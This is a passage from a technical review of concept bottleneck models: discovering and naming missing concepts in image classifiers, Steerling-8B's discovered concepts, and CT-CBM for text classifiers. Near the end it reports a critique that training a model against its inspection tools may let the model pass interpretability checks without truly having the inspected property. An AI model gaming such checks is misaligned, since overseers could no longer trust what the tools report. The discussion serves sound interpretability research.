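Because a third of the training texts describe classes, the translator has also learned what people typically write about those classes. If a vector is close to "albatross", the translator can produce a plausible remark about birds without detecting any specific property in the vector. GPT-3.5 wrote both these training texts and the fixed phrases, so similar relevance scores for the two banks could just mean that the translator imitates GPT-3.5 well.

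*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a related problem with methods in which one language model describes the internal state, or activations, of another. On some tasks, the descriptions seemed to add nothing beyond what the describing model could work out from the original input. HybridCBM's translator never sees the image, but it can also fill in details from what it learned in training.

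Researchers could check a description by converting it back into a vector and comparing the result with the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. For HybridCBM, CLIP's text encoder could convert the descriptions into vectors without extra training. Researchers could then report the cosine between each encoded description and the learned vector, which Liu and colleagues do not report.

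Even a good reconstruction would not make every detail of a description reliable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four released models of this type. Another language model, given only the descriptions, correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the original text. But the text either contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. In one case, the text gave a singer's stage name and real name. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but it gave several invented names instead of the actual one.

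When Lek and colleagues trained three such models themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Their test compares claims with the source text, so some unsupported claims may still reflect something in the activation. But the result shows that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct a vector and still be mostly wrong in its details. The description "Lays 4-6 white eggs" could pass a round trip in the same way if CLIP places it near pictures of birds.

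### Free description or choice from a list

Choosing names from a list limits the options but makes the choice easier to check, because each word has a cosine similarity to the vector and a researcher can compare the best match with the next best. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) learns directions without class labels and names each one with the closest word in a large English vocabulary. When Zhao and colleagues applied this method to birds, the names included "Worcestershire", "Debian" and "Turkmenistan", which are poor names but easy to recognize as mistakes.

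Errors in free descriptions are harder to notice because the translator tends to produce phrases that suit the subject. An incorrect egg count sounds plausible for a bird, so it is harder to recognize as a mistake than "Debian". However, free description can produce combined phrases such as "white eye ring". Its range is still limited because the translator learned its vocabulary and typical phrases from a limited set of texts.

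Another option is to describe the images instead of the vector. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) has a multimodal model name each component from the images that score highest on it, then filters out non-visual names. Human evaluation confirmed that the method avoided non-visual concepts. Because the model sees the images, it could notice an eye ring, but it may instead name another feature the images share.

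The two approaches to naming a vector also work together. A researcher could have the translator write 20 descriptions of each vector, then remove the class names and use the results as candidate names. CLIP can then rank the candidates by their cosine similarity to the vector, alongside phrases written for other vectors as a control. If the vector's best description ranks no higher than the control phrases, the vector should stay unnamed.

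## Grouping examples by their residual and asking people to name the groups

HybridCBM's translator describes a vector without using any photographs. Researchers can also search for missing concepts by starting with the photographs. They find the ones whose predictions depend on the residual, group those with similar residual vectors, and ask people what each group has in common.

No published study appears to have both grouped examples by a concept bottleneck model's residual and asked people to name the groups. A few have inspected a residual without grouping images by it. Others have grouped images or had people name the groups, but they used a network's whole representation, which mixes missing concepts with those already named.

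### From changed predictions to a proposed name

The full procedure would have five steps:

1. Run fresh images through the model with the residual on and with it off, and keep those whose predicted class changes. Separate the images that the residual corrects from those that it gets wrong.
2. Cluster the residual vectors of the images that remain. A common algorithm, k-means, assigns each image to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
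3. Show a reviewer each cluster beside similar images from outside it.
4. Ask the reviewer, who may be an expert or a vision-language model, what differs.
5. Check all the images for the proposed property, and count how many have it inside and outside the cluster.

Starting from changed predictions misses information that the residual contains but the classifier ignores. If few predictions change, the researcher can instead rank images by how much the residual changes the score of the correct class.

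Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs of animals. One cluster holds 60 of them, and a reviewer proposes the name "wet fur". The researcher then checks all 1,000 photographs for wet fur.

| | Wet fur | No wet fur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Outside it | 90 | 850 | 940 |
| Total | 144 | 856 | 1,000 |

The name "wet fur" fits 90% of the photographs in the cluster and less than 10% of the others. But the cluster contains only 54 of the 144 photographs with wet fur (37.5%), so the name is broader than the cluster. A new "wet fur" concept would also score highly on the 90 outside the cluster.

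The residual vectors of those 90 photographs help explain the gap. Some may lie close to the cluster's centre and be missing only because their predictions didn't change in the first step, which can happen when the named concepts already determine the class. Those photographs support the name. If most of the 90 lie far from the centre, the reviewer should compare them with the 54 and look for a narrower name. For example, the 54 might all show animals swimming, while the 90 show animals in the rain.

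### Reading the unnamed units one at a time

Looking at each residual unit separately would be simpler than clustering. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, tried this with a model that learns unnamed units beside its named concepts. On the CUB birds, the species error was 19.9% with the 112 named attributes alone, 18.3% with 16 unnamed units added, and 17.7% with 144 added.

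However, the units were hard to interpret. In a model of driving scenes, Sawada and Nakamura mapped the image regions that most affected individual units. In one photograph, a single unit responded to traffic signs, signals and the cars in front. They describe such units as entangled mixtures of concepts that people could understand separately, and they did not name any of the units.

They also replaced some of the named bird attributes, chosen at random, with the same number of unnamed units. Accuracy hardly changed, but the average correlation between the true attributes and their best-matching units fell about as fast as in a model without unnamed units. The unnamed units therefore preserved accuracy without individually relearning the attributes. Photographs that share a missing concept may have similar residual vectors even if no single unit represents it, which is a reason to group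 images by all the units together.

*Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wang, Hou and Chen, 2024) describes a similar model for medical images, whose new concepts were also left unnamed. Each concept has its own small layer that extracts the relevant image features. Known concepts come with text embeddings, and the model learns embeddings for the unknown ones. The table shows the diagnosis AUC, in percent, for different numbers of unknown concepts.

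| Task | Classes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles and melanomas | 2 | 90.94 | 91.77 | 93.96 | 92.20 | 93.10 |
| Skin disease | 3 | 83.19 | 84.06 | 84.11 | 84.55 | 83.67 |
| Breast ultrasound | 2 | 87.76 | 87.39 | 88.49 | 86.34 | 86.94 |
| Lung nodules | 2 | 90.15 | 90.48 | 90.48 | 90.21 | 90.11 |

Only the gain on moles and melanomas, about three points, is larger than the standard deviation across the five test folds. Wang and colleagues recommend using as many unknown concepts as there are classes. With that many, each unknown concept could become a score for one class, as in CREAM's side channel.

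A penalty discourages the learned embeddings from resembling one another or the embeddings of known concepts. But it does not compare the scores that images receive, so an unknown concept could still duplicate a known one. The published examples label the new concepts "C1" and "C2" and include heatmaps of where they respond. Wang and colleagues leave naming them to future work.

Both studies worked on a residual, but neither clustered images by it or reported an expert review of the unnamed units. The recent hybrid of Marcou and colleagues would suit a study that did both. Each of its residual units is on or off for a given image, so a researcher could group images by which units are on. Setting a residual unit by hand also shifts the named concepts that vary with it, which could give reviewers another clue to what the unit represents.

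### Residual vectors or contributions to the output

Clustering raw residual vectors can group images by differences that hardly affect the prediction. Suppose one residual unit varies between −4 and 4 but has a weight of 0.1 for some class, while another varies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 3. The first changes the class's total by at most 0.8 and the second by up to 3. K-means on the raw values would split the images mainly by the first unit. Multiplying each value by its weight before clustering gives the second unit more influence on the groups.

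The choice matters especially for Sawada and Nakamura's model because it computes new weights for every image, so the same unit value can count towards a class in one image and against it in another.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) measures how much the internal features of an ordinary image network contribute to each prediction, then clusters these contributions by fitting a separate mixture of Gaussian distributions for each class. One class can therefore have several groups, such as flamingos photographed from different distances. In a two-dimensional map, the contributions separated more clearly than the raw activations did.

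*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends the method to models that outline or locate objects. The extended method compares each new prediction with the nearest cluster centre and can flag unusual ones as outliers. Both papers cluster contributions from the network's features in general, so a researcher looking for missing concepts would keep only the contributions that pass through the residual.

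Clustering examples by their contributions can separate those that share a concept when the concept is relevant to several classes. A white eye ring, for example, counts towards some species and against others, so photographs of birds with this ring could end up in different clusters. One fix is to multiply each residual value by the overall size of its weights across all classes. Influential units then count for more, but the grouping doesn't depend on which class the model predicted.

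### How many groups to make

Too few clusters put unrelated concepts together, while too many split a single concept into several groups, each of which will look narrower than its name. In the wet-fur example, some of the 90 missing photographs might be in neighbouring clusters, one for wet dogs and another for wet bears.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) used k-means to divide each neuron's activations into five ranges. With more than five, several clusters received nearly the same label, and the labels fitted less well on average. The paper chose five for single neurons, and that number may not suit a residual with many units, but repeated names are a useful sign of too many clusters in either case. A researcher can start with more clusters than needed and merge the ones that reviewers give the same name.

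Reviewers can also form the groups themselves. *VLSlice* (2023) is a tool for finding biases in vision-language models. It merges similar images into clusters until the clusters are a set distance apart, so nobody has to choose how many there are. Users then combine whole clusters or single images into their own groups, name them, and rename them as they add images. In one walkthrough, a user browsing the clusters arrives at the concept of men's suits.

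Researchers could test how well these choices work on the synthetic robots made by Skirzyński and colleagues. Each of the 7,680 robots has nine two-valued body parts, and a known rule uses those parts to assign the robot one of two types. Feet are either flat or pointed, and each kind has five visible variants. If a researcher left foot shape out of the concept list, a good search should return all the pointed feet as one group, and a cluster with only one variant would be too narrow. At low resolution, a computer can still detect the type of mouth but people can't see it, so a search could find the right group even though no reviewer could name it.

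### Sparse autoencoders instead of clusters

K-means puts each photograph in one group, although a photograph can show both wet fur and snow. A sparse autoencoder allows for this. It turns an image's feature vector a into a much longer list of activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list. Training minimises

‖â − a‖² + λ·(sum of the activations),

where â is the rebuilt vector and λ sets how strongly training favours short lists. Each activation has its own direction in the feature space, and the images on which it is highest can serve as a group for reviewers.

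*Discover-then-Name* trained such an autoencoder on CLIP features of images from the web. The autoencoder turned each image's 1,024 numbers into 8,192 activations, and each activation was then matched to a word. In a user study, 22 people judged 15 of these activations and nine of CLIP's own features. For each, they saw 12 top images and a proposed name, and rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the name fitted it. The autoencoder's activations were rated higher on both, but those whose direction was far from any word often had no clear meaning. People saw no images from outside each group, so the study could not detect names that were too broad.

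The names helped correct a model that had learned to tell land birds from waterbirds using photographs in which the background always matched the bird. Its ten concepts included "sparrow" and "gull" but also "forest", "beach" and the meaningless "clic". Keeping only the five concepts named after birds raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 57.5% to 71.3%.

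*Discover-then-Name* decomposed the whole representation, so many of its activations would repeat concepts that an existing bottleneck already has. It also found no fine details such as the body parts of birds, so it would probably miss a white eye ring too. The paper attributes the missing details to the size and type of its training set.

*Concept-SAE* (2025) comes closer to an autoencoder for a residual. One part of it rebuilds the features from predefined concepts, and a second, "free" part learns to rebuild whatever is left:

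‖â_free + â_concept − a‖² + λ·(sum of the free activations).

The residual here is a reconstruction error, not a prediction error, so many of the free part's activations may encode lighting or background that has no effect on the predicted class. A researcher would still have to check which activations change predictions before showing them to anyone. The method does suit the task of finding missing concepts, since *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones.

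Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, use prediction errors to choose among an autoencoder's concepts. They first train an unrestricted network, called the teacher, on the same image features as the bottleneck. Each round then works as follows:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible using the concepts chosen so far, and record the remainder R for every image.
2. Take the images with the largest remainders, and find the patches that matter to the teacher but not to the current concepts.
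3. List the autoencoder concepts that are active in those patches, and favour those that are strong and appear in many of the images.
4. Add the concept whose activations c best match the remainder, as measured by ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖.

This search resembles OpenCBM's, but it compares activations and errors across images rather than the directions of vectors. On a set of ten everyday classes, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped the model recognise chainsaws. The fifteenth added small spheres, which helped it recognise golf balls.

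Stammer and colleagues removed parts of the search in turn and averaged the results over six image datasets. Consistency measures the similarity among the images or patches that activate a concept most strongly.

| Search | Concepts used | Consistency | Accuracy gap to teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 145.0 | 0.362 | −0.4 |
| No prefiltering of candidates | 165.7 | 0.345 | −0.9 |
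| No focus on overlooked patches either | 190.5 | 0.314 | −1.3 |
| Random choice | 231.3 | 0.272 | −2.1 |

Looking first at the images that the current concepts explain worst therefore gave a shorter list of more coherent concepts. This is the best recent evidence for starting from examples, although AnyBottle has no residual channel and starts with an empty concept list. A researcher could start the same search from an existing list of named concepts, but the search would still miss any concept that the autoencoder had not learned and would reproduce any misleading shortcut that the teacher relied on.

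To name the concepts, Stammer and colleagues use an automated agent that can generate or edit images to test, for example, whether a concept depends on colour or shape. They recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands. They list verifying the agent's names as future work.

### Which images to show, and to how many people

People can agree that a group is coherent and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which an object detector often failed. Two clustering algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced 40 of the groups, and another 20 were random samples of errors. For each group, three students separately described the kind of photograph they thought caused the failures.

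The researchers then collected new photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector was at least 20 points less accurate on those photographs than on the object in general. By this test, 73% of the descriptions for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors.

How well a description fitted its group did not predict whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of clustered groups. This can happen because, as in the wet-fur example, a name can fit nearly the whole cluster and also many images the reviewer never saw.

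Several students asked to see photographs from outside the group. Random ones would help little, because reviewers comparing a cluster of otters with random animals are likely to answer "otter". Better contrast images have the same class as the cluster and similar scores on the named concepts, but different residuals. After a reviewer proposes a name, a second set can show images that fit the name but lie outside the cluster, like the 90 wet-fur photographs. Johnson and colleagues suggest looking for such counter-evidence because people tend to favour examples that support their first idea.

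The same study shows why one reviewer isn't enough. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the clustered groups, and all three disagreed for 30%. If each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of finding the right name, the chance that at least two find it is 65% with three reviewers and 91% with five. Asking the same vision-language model five times would help less, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

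Fewer reviewers may be enough to judge a group that already has a clear example. In *Pattern-based Knowledge Component Extraction from Student Code Using Representation Learning* (2025), three experts in teaching programming judged each cluster of code by looking at a central example and ten others. All three rated the first 10% of the clusters, agreed perfectly on whether each was consistent and worth teaching, and then divided up the rest. But they were answering fixed questions, which are easier to agree on than names each person has to invent.

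Experts can also choose among several good explanations. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) offers an expert a varied set of concepts that help prediction, then bases its next proposals on the one the expert picks. For a residual, this would mean recomputing the clusters each time reviewers accept a name, so that they don't keep finding a concept they have already named, such as wet fur.

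Reviewers should also report groups that they would not want in the bottleneck. The filter in *Concepts from Representations* removes non-visual names and shortcuts such as the background. This makes the concept list cleaner, but if it were applied to a residual, the model would keep using the background without anyone knowing. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) instead has experts identify unwanted concepts, then retrains the model to stop relying on them.

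### A feature that pathologists could recognise

The most complete example of naming a group comes from cancer research and doesn't involve a concept bottleneck. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict survival from tissue slides of 3,652 patients. Its score improved on predictions from nine features that doctors record, so it contained information those features lacked.

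Wulczyn and colleagues clustered small patches of tissue by appearance to find out what explained the network's scores. Known features such as tumour grade explained 18% of the variation in the scores, while the clusters explained 73% to 80%. The cluster most closely linked to high risk showed poorly differentiated tumour cells next to fat. People who learned to look for this feature identified it with 87% to 95.5% accuracy.

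In 2026, a detailed tissue review in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, a study of more than 4,000 patients, again linked contact between tumour and fat to high scores from a deep-learning model. But the scores also rose with known risk factors, including tumour grade and spread to the lymph nodes, so reviewers who start from a whole score have to separate new features from familiar ones themselves.

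*Uncovering Hidden Prognostic Patterns in Colorectal Cancer Histology Using Unsupervised Learning* divided 23,341 patches from 493 patients into 30 clusters, three of which were consistently linked to survival. Adding those three to tumour stage, lymph-node stage and grade improved predictions by a modest but statistically significant amount. The clusters were based on the whole appearance of the tissue, so they too may partly repeat what stage and grade describe.

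## Reading discovered concepts in text models

Language models, unlike the image models above, have a vocabulary that can supply candidate names for an unnamed direction. The last step of a language model multiplies its internal state by a matrix to get a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) it could produce. Multiplying a direction by the same matrix shows which tokens that direction makes more likely, and a reader can look for what those tokens have in common.

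The company Guide Labs used this method on Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept bottleneck built in from the start. The model has more than 33,000 supervised concepts, which it learned from labelled text, and about 100,000 discovered concepts, which had no names when training ended.

### Three parts of a hidden state

Steerling-8B learned from 1.35 trillion tokens by filling in masked ones. At each position, the network computes a hidden state h, a vector that summarises the token and its context. An ordinary language model sends h straight to the output matrix. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, Steerling-8B first rewrites it as

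h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

Each concept, supervised or discovered, has a learned embedding, which is a vector with the same dimension as h, and an activation between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from h. The vector k̂ is the sum of the supervised concepts' embeddings, each multiplied by its activation, and û is the same sum for the discovered concepts. The remainder is ε = h − k̂ − û. Together, û and ε take the place of the image models' residual channel, and û divides part of that channel into pieces that a person can try to name.

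The output matrix is linear, so the score of any token y splits exactly into three terms:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the row of the matrix for that token. Each of the first two terms splits further into one contribution per concept. Suppose a concept for British spelling has an activation of 0.9, and its embedding has a dot product of 2 with the row for "colour" and −1 with the row for "color". It then adds 1.8 to the score of "colour" and takes 0.9 from the score of "color". Switching it off would narrow the gap between them by 2.7, which cuts the odds of "colour" over "color" by a factor of about 15.

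*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no remainder ε. It fed only k̂ + û to the output matrix, so every prediction had to go through concepts. The later model kept ε because removing it reduced the model's capability too much. To limit the model's dependence on ε, training applied dropout to it, at a rate of 0.1 at first and 0.3 in a later stage, which also restricted each prediction to the 32 most active supervised concepts and the 128 most active discovered ones.

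### What shapes the discovered concepts

The supervised concepts come from a library called Atlas. To build it, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, or chunks, and grouped the tags into concepts. It then trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text. The labels show that a concept occurs in a chunk but not at which token, so the concept loss compares each label with the probability that the concept is active at least once in the chunk. For a chunk of two tokens with activations of 0.5 and 0.6, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

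The discovered concepts have no labels. Two other losses shape them, alongside the usual loss for predicting tokens. The reconstruction loss is the average over tokens of

‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖²,

where k̂_true is the supervised part as it would be if every activation matched its label. The discovered concepts thus learn to rebuild whatever the labelled concepts leave out of h. Because the target uses the labels and not the model's own activations, it does not reward discovered concepts for correcting mistakes in the supervised ones, as some image residuals do.

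However, the target is accurate only where the labels are. If a chunk has the label "SQL", the target subtracts the SQL embedding at every token in the chunk, even at a word such as "the", where h may contain nothing about SQL. If the labelling model misses a supervised concept, the target still contains it, and a discovered concept may duplicate it.

The independence loss is meant to prevent such copies. It works like the decorrelation penalty on image residuals, but is applied to k̂ and û, so it also detects only linear relationships. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defends this choice on the grounds that the output score is a linear function of the two parts.

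The separation weakened during training on instructions. The independence loss had fallen from 1.91 after the main training run to 1.55 after a second stage, which extended the penalty to overlap between k̂ and ε, but it then rose to 2.86. A discovered concept that looks new in the base model may therefore overlap more with the supervised ones in the version that follows instructions.

Both losses act on the sum û, so neither rewards an individual discovered concept for having a single meaning or for differing from the others. The embeddings also can't vary independently. To save memory, Guide Labs stores them as the product of two smaller matrices with an inner dimension of 256, so each of the roughly 100,000 embeddings is a weighted sum of the same 256 vectors.

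### Naming a concept from its top tokens

To name discovered concept j, a researcher multiplies its embedding U_j by the whole output matrix W:

s_j = W·U_j.

This gives one number for each of the 100,281 tokens in the vocabulary. The researcher sorts the tokens by this number, reads the top ones and labels any theme they share. The method doesn't require running any text through the model.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports a concept for British spellings and another that groups words for "you" in six languages. Others separate spelled-out numbers from digits, or respond to typing errors. Another is for broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software decodes text incorrectly.

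Spelling and encoding are plausible missing concepts because they concern a passage's form, while Atlas mostly describes what a passage is about. They also help with the task, since a text that has used "colour" is more likely to continue with "favourite" than "favorite".

For comparison, Guide Labs projected randomly chosen neurons from three other language models into their vocabularies and found no clear themes. This is a weak baseline, because few researchers expect a single neuron in an ordinary model to represent one concept. Directions found by a sparse autoencoder would have been a fairer comparison. The post also invites readers to match five labels to five lists of tokens. A discovered concept's label comes from those same tokens, so a correct match only shows that the label summarises the list.

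### What the top tokens leave out

A list of top tokens shows how a concept affects the output, but not when the concept is active, because a separate network computes the activation and the projection doesn't use that network's weights. The British-spelling concept might be active throughout British texts or only in British newspaper articles, and the list would be the same in either case. To tell which is true, a researcher would have to read the passages where the activation is highest, along with British passages where it is low.

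The list of top tokens also omits the tokens that a concept makes less likely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives an example from the supervised set, a concept for academic and commercial publishing. Subtracting its contribution from the output scores lowered the scores of words about publishing, as intended, but raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", which the concept had been suppressing. Guide Labs changed its suppression method to leave the scores of such words unchanged, but a complete description of the concept would still have to include them.

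Some concepts have no characteristic words. The paper's definition of a concept includes sarcasm and step-by-step reasoning, and a sarcastic passage can use the same words as a sincere one. A discovered concept for sarcasm might produce a meaningless list of words and remain unnamed, even if the concept worked perfectly. The method is best at finding concepts closely tied to particular words, and all the published examples above are of this kind.

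### Comparing discovered and supervised concepts

Guide Labs scored the supervised and discovered concepts for coherence, using the harmonic mean of three measures computed from the model's representations: separation, concentration and coherence in a narrower sense. Supervised concepts centred around 0.35–0.45 and discovered ones around 0.20–0.30, with substantial overlap. One low measure can pull a harmonic mean down sharply, so that 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.24. We therefore can't tell from the combined score whether a typical discovered concept is mediocre on all three measures or poor on one.

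A language model then rated each concept from 0 to 10 on three other qualities, based on its top tokens and label. The two groups came out much alike:

| Measure | Supervised | Discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (0 to 1) | 0.35–0.45 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Crispness (0 to 10) | 7–8 | 7–8 |
| Usefulness (0 to 10) | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| Controversiality (0 to 10) | 0–2 | 0–2 |

The similar ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The judge saw no passages in which a concept was active, so it could only assess whether the tokens and label went together. This favors discovered concepts, because their labels were written to fit their tokens, while the labels of supervised concepts came from Atlas before the model existed. Guide Labs did not report ratings for random mixtures of the same 256 vectors, which would show how high the judge rates a token list that doesn't reflect a concept.

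The gap in coherence is also hard to interpret because the supervised concepts received an extra training signal. For each one, Guide Labs listed the tokens that are unusually common in text with that label. A short phase of the second training stage then trained the concept to make those tokens more likely. The discovered concepts had no labels and so no such lists, which may partly explain their lower coherence.

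Guide Labs does not report moving any discovered concept into the supervised set. It fixed the concept library before training and lists growing or adaptive libraries as future work. Adding British spelling to the supervised set would mean labelling the training text for it, giving it a supervised embedding and training the model further. One could then check whether the original discovered concept became less active.

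### Adding concepts to a text classifier step by step

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) introduces CT-CBM, a method for text classifiers that adds concepts to the bottleneck and uses a residual channel to decide when to stop. The method starts with a language model already trained on the task, such as BERT trained to sort news articles by subject. It freezes the model and builds a bottleneck on its text embedding f(x).

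The candidate concepts have names from the start. A language model with nine billion parameters lists the topics of each text, a clustering algorithm groups similar topics, and the language model names each group. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both belong to the group "supernatural entities". The method can also use a concept list from another source.

Each candidate then receives a score:

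1. Find its direction γ, which is the average embedding of the texts that have the concept minus the average of those that don't.
2. Measure its importance. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, estimates how much each dimension of f(x) contributed to the score of the correct class. The importance is the absolute dot product of γ with these contributions, averaged over the training texts.
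3. Measure its identifiability. Predict that the concept is present in a text if γ·f(x) is above the median, and compare the predictions with the labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.
4. Multiply importance by identifiability.

The median in the third step puts rare concepts at a disadvantage because the rule always predicts that half the texts have the concept. If only 10% do, even a perfect direction gives a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.33. A perfect direction for a concept present in half the texts could give an F1 of 1. The rare concept would then need three times the importance to rank equally with the common one. Yet the concepts missing from an incomplete list may be rare ones.

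Bhan and colleagues also group candidates that tend to occur in the same texts. They fill the first bottleneck with high-scoring concepts from different groups until at least 99% of the training texts have one or more of them. In each later round, they add one concept per group.

In every round, they train one classifier on the concepts alone and another that adds a residual layer reading the whole embedding, as in the post-hoc hybrid for images. The search stops when the accuracy without the residual reaches 95% of the accuracy with it. For example, if the classifier with the residual scores 92%, the one without it must score at least 87.4%. They then remove the residual, leaving a model that uses only named concepts.

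The residual therefore measures how much is missing but does not help to find it. The scores come from the original classifier and do not change as the bottleneck grows, so a high-ranking concept may repeat information that the chosen concepts already provide. The grouping reduces this risk, but only for concepts that occur in the same texts. TBM, an older method that Bhan and colleagues describe, does search the errors by having GPT-4 propose new concepts from misclassified examples. But it also needs GPT-4 to score the concepts for every prediction.

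### A short list with nearly the same accuracy

The table gives the results for BERT. C3M is an earlier text bottleneck that adds concepts written by a language model to human-labelled ones, and both methods drew on its candidate list. Detection is the F1 score for predicting the concepts themselves.

| Task | Original accuracy (%) | C3M accuracy (%) | CT-CBM accuracy (%) | C3M concepts | CT-CBM concepts | C3M detection (%) | CT-CBM detection (%) |
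|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 91.0 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 41 | 12 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 63 | 18 | 79.5 | 92.9 |
| Legal clauses | 95.6 | 97.0 | 96.1 | 78 | 13 | 64.7 | 80.2 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 57 | 15 | 53.5 | 62.3 |
| Film genres | 91.7 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 68 | 14 | 68.7 | 84.5 |

CT-CBM performs as well or nearly as well as the original classifier on four tasks, with less than a third as many concepts as C3M. Its concept detection scores are better partly because it favours concepts that are easy to detect, while C3M keeps the whole list. When CT-CBM's own small language model supplied the candidate concepts, the detection score on the news task fell to 52.1%.

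The medical abstracts show a weakness in the stopping rule. Under the rule, the final model's concept list counts as complete, although the model scores six points below the original classifier. If the rule held on the test texts, the version with the residual scored at most 59.7%. Comparing the final model with that version would then have missed about half the gap to the original classifier, because the residual version had also lost accuracy.

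A control experiment suggests that the importance score matters less than one would expect from the design. Bhan and colleagues replaced it with random numbers, kept the grouping and the identifiability score, and repeated the training ten times. Accuracy averaged 90.5% on news (90.6% with the full method), 99.5% on encyclopedia entries (also 99.5% with the full method) and 91.7% on film genres (92.7% with the full method). The number of concepts also hardly changed. But detection fell on two tasks, from 92.9% to 78.6% on encyclopedia entries and from 84.5% to 71.9% on film genres.

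One explanation is that BERT had already learned the task, so its embedding separates the classes well. A linear classifier can tell the news task's four classes apart with three suitable scores. A dozen graded concept scores can easily carry the class information whatever the concepts are called, as the scores for absent digits did in the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues.

In one example from the news task, changing the word "stock" to "man" switched the prediction for an article from business to sport. In the bottleneck, the concept changed from "financial terms related to money" to "acronyms/initials", although "man" is neither an acronym nor a set of initials. Bhan and colleagues describe this as a concept misunderstanding. Correcting concept scores by hand still helped slightly, with four corrections raising accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8% on news and from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres.

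### Do labels learned in training have to be true?

When Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, the LessWrong user simulus objected in *simulus shortform* to training a model's activations to match labelled concepts, because this could make the model appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Simulus called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to pass a tool's checks without having the property those checks were meant to detect.

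A concept's causal effect on the output scores follows from the architecture. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) notes that the concepts feed into these scores through a linear path and that people can edit their contributions. If the British-spelling concept adds 1.8 to the score of "colour", removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 1.8. A separate classifier trained to detect British spelling in the hidden state would offer no such guarantee, because the model might not use what the classifier detects.

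But the arithmetic doesn't depend on the labels, so shuffling the concepts' names would leave every contribution unchanged. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore distinguishes causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. Its example is a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's reported contribution to a prediction would be correct, but the label would give only part of the reason for it.

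The split is exact by definition. Since ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, the three parts always add up to h, even if the concept embeddings are random. An edit to a concept therefore only works if ε keeps its old value, because recomputing ε would cancel the edit. The split is more informative when less is left to ε. Guide Labs reports that the concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to output scores, but that share includes the discovered concepts, most of which no person has checked.

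The concept loss also doesn't guarantee that a supervised activation means what its label says. It is satisfied if the concept is active at any one token in a labelled chunk, so the concept could respond to the wrong word. It also trains the activation to predict the label without limiting what other information the activation carries. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses this second problem by also predicting the concept's internal representation from the concept. If the concept alone is enough to predict the representation, the representation contains little else. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that most concept bottlenecks have no protection against either inaccurate detection or leakage.

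Steering experiments show that a concept can contribute to a model's output and still be hard to use for steering. Guide Labs added the directions of 72 concepts, one at a time, to the hidden states in earlier layers, then had a language model rate the generated text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for text quality. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength tested.

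The second training stage therefore included phases that taught the model to respond to these additions, and the steering scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. These phases made the concepts more useful as controls, but they also rewarded supervised concepts for promoting words typical of their labels, so the top tokens are less independent evidence that the labels are right. A separate human study tested whether people recognise the supervised concepts.

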